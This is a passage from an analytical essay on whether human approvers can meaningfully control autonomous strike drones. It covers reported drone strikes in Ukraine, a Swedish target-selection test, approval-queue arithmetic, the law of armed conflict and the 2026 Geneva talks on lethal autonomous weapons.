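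People are the worst case, because a fighter can surrender or be wounded, and a camera may not distinguish a fighter from a farmer. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a claim that ten Ukrainian quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut two years earlier with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Such an order endangers any civilians in the area. A later article in Small Wars Journal (2026) traces the claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it.

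In July 2026, a Russian drone that had reportedly selected its own target hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, according to the OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026). That entry, a machine-written summary of press reports, doesn't include what limits the Russian operators had set. They may have intended to hit a petrol station, but if they didn't, the strike is the kind of error to expect when a drone chooses targets in a city.

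Some operators fall between these cases, choosing the place but leaving the timing to the drones. Firstpost, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes three Ukrainian drones that received a target zone and decided among themselves when to attack. A person had assessed the Russian position, but perhaps nobody checked it again just before the strike, and someone new could have arrived by then.

### The Swedish test of January 2026

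A Swedish test is the clearest public example of a machine choosing within limits set by people. The AI company Scaleout Systems put its software on a cheap loitering munition from BAE Systems Bofors, a type of drone that searches before it attacks. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that people set the parameters and pressed start, and that the standby pilot never had to step in. The article's headline also credits a map drawn by people.

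Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a drone that detected and located several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, and the whole mission took less than 320. If it had requested approval at the end of the search, an approver would have had at most two minutes before the strike. The request would also have needed a working radio link, and the designers wanted a drone that could operate without one because an enemy can jam the link.

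Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* says the onboard software chose targets according to "mission requirements" and what the drone observed. The company's February article explains such a ranking in more detail, though Tom's Hardware treats the demonstration it describes as a separate one. The software gives every detected object a weighted score and keeps the ranking up to date. If a higher-scoring object comes into view, the drone can switch to it without human approval. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides, before take-off, which of two unforeseen objects the drone will attack.

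If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and resumes the attack when it detects the target again with enough confidence. That works for a lone vehicle on a snowfield, but on a street the drone could mistake a second vehicle of the same type for the first.

The forecast that people approved in January was about as easy as such forecasts get, because the organizers presumably knew every vehicle on the range and no civilians were driving through. At the front in Ukraine, both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so a parameter that names a vehicle model wouldn't reliably separate enemies from friends. Scaleout acknowledges that snow, camouflage and new kinds of target degrade its detection models, and that heavy fog made detection harder in the demonstration. The test shows that a small drone can carry out this kind of approval, but Scaleout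 has published no rate of mistaken choices, so it is unclear how often the drone would attack the wrong vehicle.

### Changing the review

If requests still need individual answers, the force can try to make each minute of review more effective. It could show approvers the evidence against attacking first, such as a child in the video, a recent change to the building or an earlier refusal. If this made a 30-second review as informative as a one-minute review, an approver with 120 requests an hour would catch 20 percent of invalid requests instead of 4.5 percent, and invalid approvals would fall from 11.5 to 9.6 an hour.

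The evidence for opening each request with the case against a strike is indirect. In the Canadian experiments that Bryant summarized, participants' sensitivity rose when the display made an aid's unreliability visible, but the experiments did not test the order in which people see evidence. The child on the Kabul video and the analyst's note about the Minab site suggest that it could help. But a person or a program has to find such evidence, and software limited to the main database would have missed the Minab note. If every request opens with the same cautions, approvers will learn to skip them.

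A forced minimum delay is easier to impose. It prevents reflexive approvals, but experiments on visual search have had mixed results on whether slowing people down helps them find rare items. It also lengthens the queue. For the approver with seven drones and exponentially distributed reviews, a minimum of one minute per review raises the average wait from 4.7 to 6.4 minutes, and the approver spends some of the added time looking at targets they have already judged.

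The clock for a minimum delay should also start when the approver opens the evidence. If it starts when the recommendation appears, 69 percent of that approver's requests will have waited longer than a five-second minimum before anyone opens them, and the approver could then approve them at once.

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently catches 46 percent of invalid requests and either can refuse, together they catch 71 percent, but wrong refusals double to 3.6 percent. If they always make the same mistakes, as may have happened in Kabul, they catch no more than one person would. In visual search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, pairs did no better than single searchers.

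Reserving the second review for high-risk cases keeps the workload manageable but still adds delay. If one request in five needs it, the three approvers with twenty drones are busy 80 percent of the time instead of 67, and the average wait for each review rises from 0.9 minutes to about 2.2. A high-risk request waits twice, so it is the most likely to miss its window. If the system holds fire by default, many of the hardest cases would lapse, which a force may reasonably accept.

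### What waiting costs

Many soldiers object to all these safeguards because they face enemy fire. StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2026) argues that AI lets its users shoot first, and that "anything that disrupts that process degrades the ability of friendly forces to survive". The Cipher Brief accepts that human review can be both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage against an enemy that doesn't use it.

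The objection is strong for a target that is about to attack. Suppose that a rocket launcher fires at an unpredictable moment, on average ten minutes after a drone finds it. The chance that it fires during the review is 7 percent if the review takes 42 seconds, 18 percent if it takes two minutes, and 88 percent if it takes 21 minutes. Cutting the review from two minutes to 42 seconds therefore keeps about one launcher in nine from firing during the review, but under the earlier assumptions the approver catches 10 percent of invalid requests instead of 46 percent. The shorter review is defensible if the launcher is aimed at a crowded barracks and stands in an empty field.

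For a warehouse or a commander's house, the same calculation shows almost no benefit from fast approval, because the building poses no immediate threat and will usually still be there in an hour. The objection therefore supports putting urgent threats at the front of the queue and preparing the rules for them in advance, but not approving everything quickly. However, a force that gets used to approving strikes on launchers quickly may well do the same for houses.

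Commanders could also measure the effects of delay. An article on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief criticizes the debate about human control as "overwhelmingly normative rather than empirical". A force that lets requests lapse can keep watching some of those targets and record how many later fired, how many escaped, and how many turned out to be civilian.

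## Judging a claim of meaningful human control

An armed force that keeps its requests within its approvers' capacity will probably claim meaningful human control, but a force that exceeds that capacity may claim it too. The number of strikes that people approved can sometimes disprove the claim but can't prove it.

If five approvers answer 400 requests in an hour, and even the quickest adequate check takes two minutes, at least 250 requests did not get an adequate check. With only 40 requests, they would have enough time for each, but that wouldn't show that they spent it on the evidence or that the evidence was any good.

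The claimant could still defend the 400 by arguing that a commander exercised control earlier, when choosing the area, the weapon and the types of target. If that counts as control, the calculation is irrelevant. What a throughput figure proves therefore depends on what control means, which people have disputed for more than a decade.

### Control over each attack

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The coalition argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon they do not meaningfully control.

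The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that helped found the coalition, said in 2014 what meaningful human control would require. The person must know the situation in the target area, take an active mental part in the attack, have "sufficient time for deliberation" about the target and the likely harm, and be able to call the attack off quickly. Throughput figures bear most directly on this position. The word "sufficient" sets no exact minimum, but an approver who has 42 seconds for a check that takes several minutes clearly doesn't have sufficient time.

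Applying this standard to every weapon would rule out most defences against a salvo of missiles. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, avoid that problem by grading control on a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, a person studies the situation and picks the target. At the second, software suggests several targets and a person chooses. At the third, software picks one target and a person must approve it (approval by consent). At the fourth, the attack goes ahead unless a person vetoes it (approval by exception). At the fifth, the weapon acts without human involvement.

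Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the highest levels of human control by default. They accept weaker control only under agreed exceptions, which depend on the mission, the surroundings and how the weapon performs. For example, a time-limited veto could be enough for a system that shoots down incoming missiles. They expect the person both to act as a fail-safe when the weapon goes wrong and to be answerable for the attack. An approver who says yes to everything remains answerable but is useless as a fail-safe, so a system can fall short of their standard even if a person approves every strike.

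The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, relies more on limiting what a weapon may attack. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not put civilians, or wounded and surrendering soldiers, at significant risk.

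The ICRC's proposed rules would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. The working paper contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries troops temporarily and then returns to carrying passengers. A weapon that still treated the bus as a target would hit civilians. Under these rules, a force could use an autonomous weapon against radars without approving each strike, as long as people could anticipate and limit the weapon's effects. Counting approvals would therefore do little to show whether the force had met the ICRC's conditions.

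### Judgment before launch

In the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) argues that the debate has fixated on the last steps of a strike. In his view, people always control an autonomous weapon because they design it, give it a mission, and decide when and where to use it. He wants the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment across the whole engagement process and focus less on what an operator can do after activation.

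Deveraux's framework begins with training and certifying the people who plan for these weapons. For each mission, planners would work through a checklist and set restrictions on targets and situations. Once a certified staff had planned a lawful engagement, a commander would have the authority to launch, as with other destructive munitions. Deveraux warns against reserving that authority for unnecessarily senior officers. If the weapon hit something unintended, the force would investigate and share the lessons, perhaps through a database like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety.

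The Australian researcher Kate Devitt makes a related case for "meaningful human command". She compares orders for autonomous weapons to advance care directives, in which patients who can still think clearly decide how doctors should treat them later. A commander would deliberate before the battle and write down what the weapon may do once events move too fast for anyone to follow.

The Kabul and Minab strikes support part of this argument, because both went wrong well before the final approval. But if designing and launching a weapon were enough for control, every weapon would pass the test. Deveraux's requirements are stricter, because a commander can skip the checklist and a staff can lack the certification.

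Moving the judgment earlier doesn't remove the limit on people's time, because planners also have only so many hours. It changes the calculation to

most strikes possible = missions approved × engagements allowed per mission

A team that needs four hours to plan a mission properly can approve six missions a day if it works around the clock. If each mission allows ten engagements, that means up to 60 strikes a day. If the commander raises the allowance to 100, the same planning covers up to 600 strikes, and planning time hardly limits the number of strikes. A force that relies on planning should therefore state how many engagements each mission allows, for how long, and over what area.

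### Blame for approvals at speed

An approval that takes a few seconds may do more to protect commanders than civilians. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Critics who see fast approvals this way consider the human decision a legal fiction. The log records that an officer approved the strike, but not that a commander sent that officer sixty requests an hour. Bode and Watts found that officials have tended to blame individuals after air defence accidents, which offers some support for this view.

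These critics agree with Deveraux that the final approval is a poor place to look for control, but they can disagree about what to do instead. A force could send fewer requests so that approvers have time to refuse, or it could drop individual approvals and hold the commander responsible for everything the weapon does. The second option makes responsibility clearer but removes a check that sometimes works. In the earlier example, an approver with 42 seconds per request still caught about one in ten invalid requests.

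Even that weak check can do harm if commanders overrate it. Suppose a commander lowers the software's confidence threshold because a person reviews every request, and invalid requests double from six to twelve an hour. An approver who catches one in ten would allow almost eleven mistaken strikes an hour, compared with six under the old threshold with no approver at all.

### What the law of armed conflict requires

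Forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them, duties that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out in detail. An attack is disproportionate if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or the harm would be excessive. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one.

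The protocol sets no minimum review time because the time needed depends on the case. Ten seconds may be enough for an incoming ballistic missile, but eight hours were not enough to identify an aid worker in a white Corolla.

The law of armed conflict limits how many targets one approval can cover in a populated area. Attackers may not bombard several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. One approval could therefore cover ten launchers in a desert far more easily than ten houses in a city.

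States commonly define "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances. This definition might excuse an approver who can't spend twenty minutes on each of sixty requests an hour, but the duty to verify targets also binds whoever planned the attack. Unlike the approver, a commander can add approvers, launch fewer drones or let unanswered requests expire. A commander who knew about the overload and could have relieved it would struggle to argue that better verification wasn't feasible. The case against the commander is weaker when the enemy sets the pace, as in a missile attack.

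A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal concluded that commanders must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about targets before an attack. But the committee left them some discretion over how to use their resources, so a shortage of approvers would not automatically make an attack unlawful.

Convicting a commander would be harder. Under the protocol, superiors are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion, and did not take feasible steps to stop it. A log showing 133 percent utilization for three weeks would help prove that the commander knew about the overload, but not that subordinates were committing crimes, because an honest mistake about a target usually isn't a crime. Known overload is probably more useful as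 evidence that a state failed in its duty to verify targets. The UN mission that investigated the Minab strike made such a finding without measuring anyone's review time.

### What the written rules leave out

The table compares three texts' coverage of the quantities that determine how many engagements one person can approve. The third text, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is a draft by the group of government experts that discusses lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva.

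| Text | Time | Approver's workload | Number of engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | No minimum for verifying a target | No limit | No limit |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Weapon must finish within the time its operators intended, stop, or ask for more input | No limit | No limit |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | States should restrict how long an operation lasts | No limit | States should restrict how many engagements a weapon carries out by itself |

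The American directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", could fit either a two-minute review or a two-second one. Deveraux also points out that the directive describes in detail how officials approve the development of autonomous weapons but gives little guidance on using them.

A Senate committee's draft defence bill would put the same phrase into law. The Pentagon could then no longer drop it by rewriting its own policy, but the phrase would be no clearer unless Congress defined it. The draft also requires records of target selection, which would help investigators reconstruct what the software did, but they would also need to know how long the approver looked at each request and how often that person refused. The five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes is specific, but too short for a considered approval. Congress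 could instead cap the request rate at the highest rate at which approvers had passed a test with planted invalid requests. That cap would be lower for targets that take longer to check, but harder to write into a statute than a fixed number of seconds.

The Geneva draft comes closest to a throughput limit because it would restrict one of the two factors in the calculation for planned missions, but it leaves each state to choose the maximum. The draft also calls for states to reduce automation bias, train operators and provide understandable interfaces. These measures could help an approver, but the draft doesn't call for states to check whether the approver has time to use the interface.

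It also defines the weapons it covers as those that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A drone that cannot fire without a person's approval therefore seems to fall outside the definition, even if that person approves everything after one second. A force could avoid rules on human control by having someone approve every engagement without assessing it.

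### The September 2026 text

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair reported that the group had adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September. The delegates had stopped the clock that Friday and actually finished early on Saturday morning.

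The limit on engagements was still in the draft when the last week of talks began. In a statement on 1 September, Human Rights Watch urged states to keep it, along with limits on time, area, scale and type of target (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). On 3 September, the chair moved the paragraphs on the human role to informal talks, so the public transcripts don't show how delegates settled the wording (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

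Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. States including Russia and the United States insisted on removing references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text also no longer refers to design, development or ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch doesn't list the limit on engagements among the deletions, which suggests but doesn't prove that the limit remains in the text. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced through last-minute deletions of important paragraphs.

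According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair also recorded that the group understood some of its terms to refer to what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, a drone that can fire by itself would probably count as autonomous even if its users have set it to ask for approval first, but one that can't fire without approval would not.

The chair's explanation of "specific group of targets" affects what a claimant may count as one approval. The phrase means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and let the weapon find the members, the weapon still counts as autonomous. A force could therefore count its approval of an attack on one column of tanks as a single decision, but not its approval of an attack on "all tanks in this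 valley."

Several governments have said they don't regard the text as a new standard. Türkiye stated for the record that the text's references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing law, and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. The United States had sought flexibility on human judgment, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

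The December draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the word "meaningful" doesn't appear in it. A side event during the September session, listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. A force that claims meaningful human control can't rely on the December draft for a definition.

### Two more years of talks

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a mandate for two more years of work. The expert group will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reported. The conference settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

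Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. By September, 70 of the 128 parties had backed negotiations on a treaty, but the convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN resolution in October.

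This process seems unlikely to produce a binding limit on requests per approver, because Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of control and could block such a limit. For at least two years, then, anyone judging a claim of meaningful human control will have to rely on evidence that the claimant chooses to provide.

### Figures a claimant should disclose

Suppose a defence ministry says its drones are under meaningful human control because a trained officer approves every strike. The table lists the figures the ministry should disclose and its hypothetical answers.

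| Figure | What it helps to check | The ministry's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Peak request rate | Whether approvers could keep up in the busiest hour | 90 an hour |
| Approvers on shift at the peak | How much review time they had | 6 |
| Distribution of review times | How many answers came too quickly for a proper check | 2.5 minutes on average, but under 20 seconds for a tenth of requests |
| Timeout default | Whether weapons fire when nobody answers | Hold fire, and almost no requests lapse |
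| Refusals, and the share of invalid requests in an independently checked sample | Whether approvers refuse as often as they should | 4 percent refused, and 20 of 200 sampled requests invalid |
| Planted-case results | How well approvers tell invalid requests from valid ones | 2 of 124 invalid requests approved, and 15 of 125 valid requests refused |

The ministry has to give the peak rate because a monthly average would hide the hours when approvers had to rush. It should also break down the last four rows by type of target, since approvers who do well with rocket launchers may do badly with houses.

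A force could reasonably object to publishing all this, because an enemy who knew that six approvers can handle about 100 requests an hour would know how many decoys it takes to overwhelm them. The force should still collect the figures, but it could give them only to cleared inspectors or a parliamentary committee and publish only their verdict.

### Judging the ministry's claim

Ninety requests an hour at 2.5 minutes each make 225 minutes of work, and six approvers have 360 minutes available. If reviews take as long at the peak as they do on average, the approvers are busy 63 percent of the time. That is below the 70 percent limit from the simulator studies, so the ministry's claim meets the capacity test. The default is also the safer one for strikes on the ground.

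Quick refusals of obvious errors could explain only some of the very short reviews. Approvers refused only 4 percent of requests, so they must have approved at least 6 percent in under 20 seconds each. Experienced officers might have recognized launchers in open country that quickly, but if the targets were houses, nobody checked them.

The approvers' excellent results on the planted cases don't match their refusal rate in service. They missed two of 124 planted cases, so the ministry can claim with 95 percent confidence that they miss fewer than 5 percent of such requests. In the test, they refused almost every invalid request and 12 percent of valid ones. If they behaved the same way in service, where about a tenth of requests are invalid, they would refuse about 21 percent of all requests, but they refuse only 4 percent.

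Even if all those refusals were correct, the approvers let through at least 60 percent of the invalid requests. The sample of 200 is small, so the true share of invalid requests could be as low as 6 percent, but even then the approvers would have let through about a third of them. They were evidently much more suspicious in the test than they are at work, perhaps because they recognized the test or because the tester sent requests more slowly. The ministry has shown that its officers have the time and ability to catch invalid requests, but by its own figures they often don't, so the claim fails on this evidence.

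The ministry could repeat the test at 90 requests an hour, without the approvers' knowledge. If they did equally well and their refusals in service rose to match, the ministry could fairly claim that its officers' approvals depend on whether a request is valid. The claim would cover only the kinds of error the tester had planted, and only rates of up to 90 requests an hour with six approvers.

Passing the test wouldn't make every strike lawful. At the peak, nine requests an hour are invalid, and an approver who misses 5 percent of them would approve one about every two hours. Deveraux would also want to know who chose the area and the types of target, which none of the six figures covers. A tester who picks valid requests from the force's own database can also repeat the database's mistakes. The school in Minab could have been included in the test as a valid target, and an approver who refused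 it would have been marked wrong.
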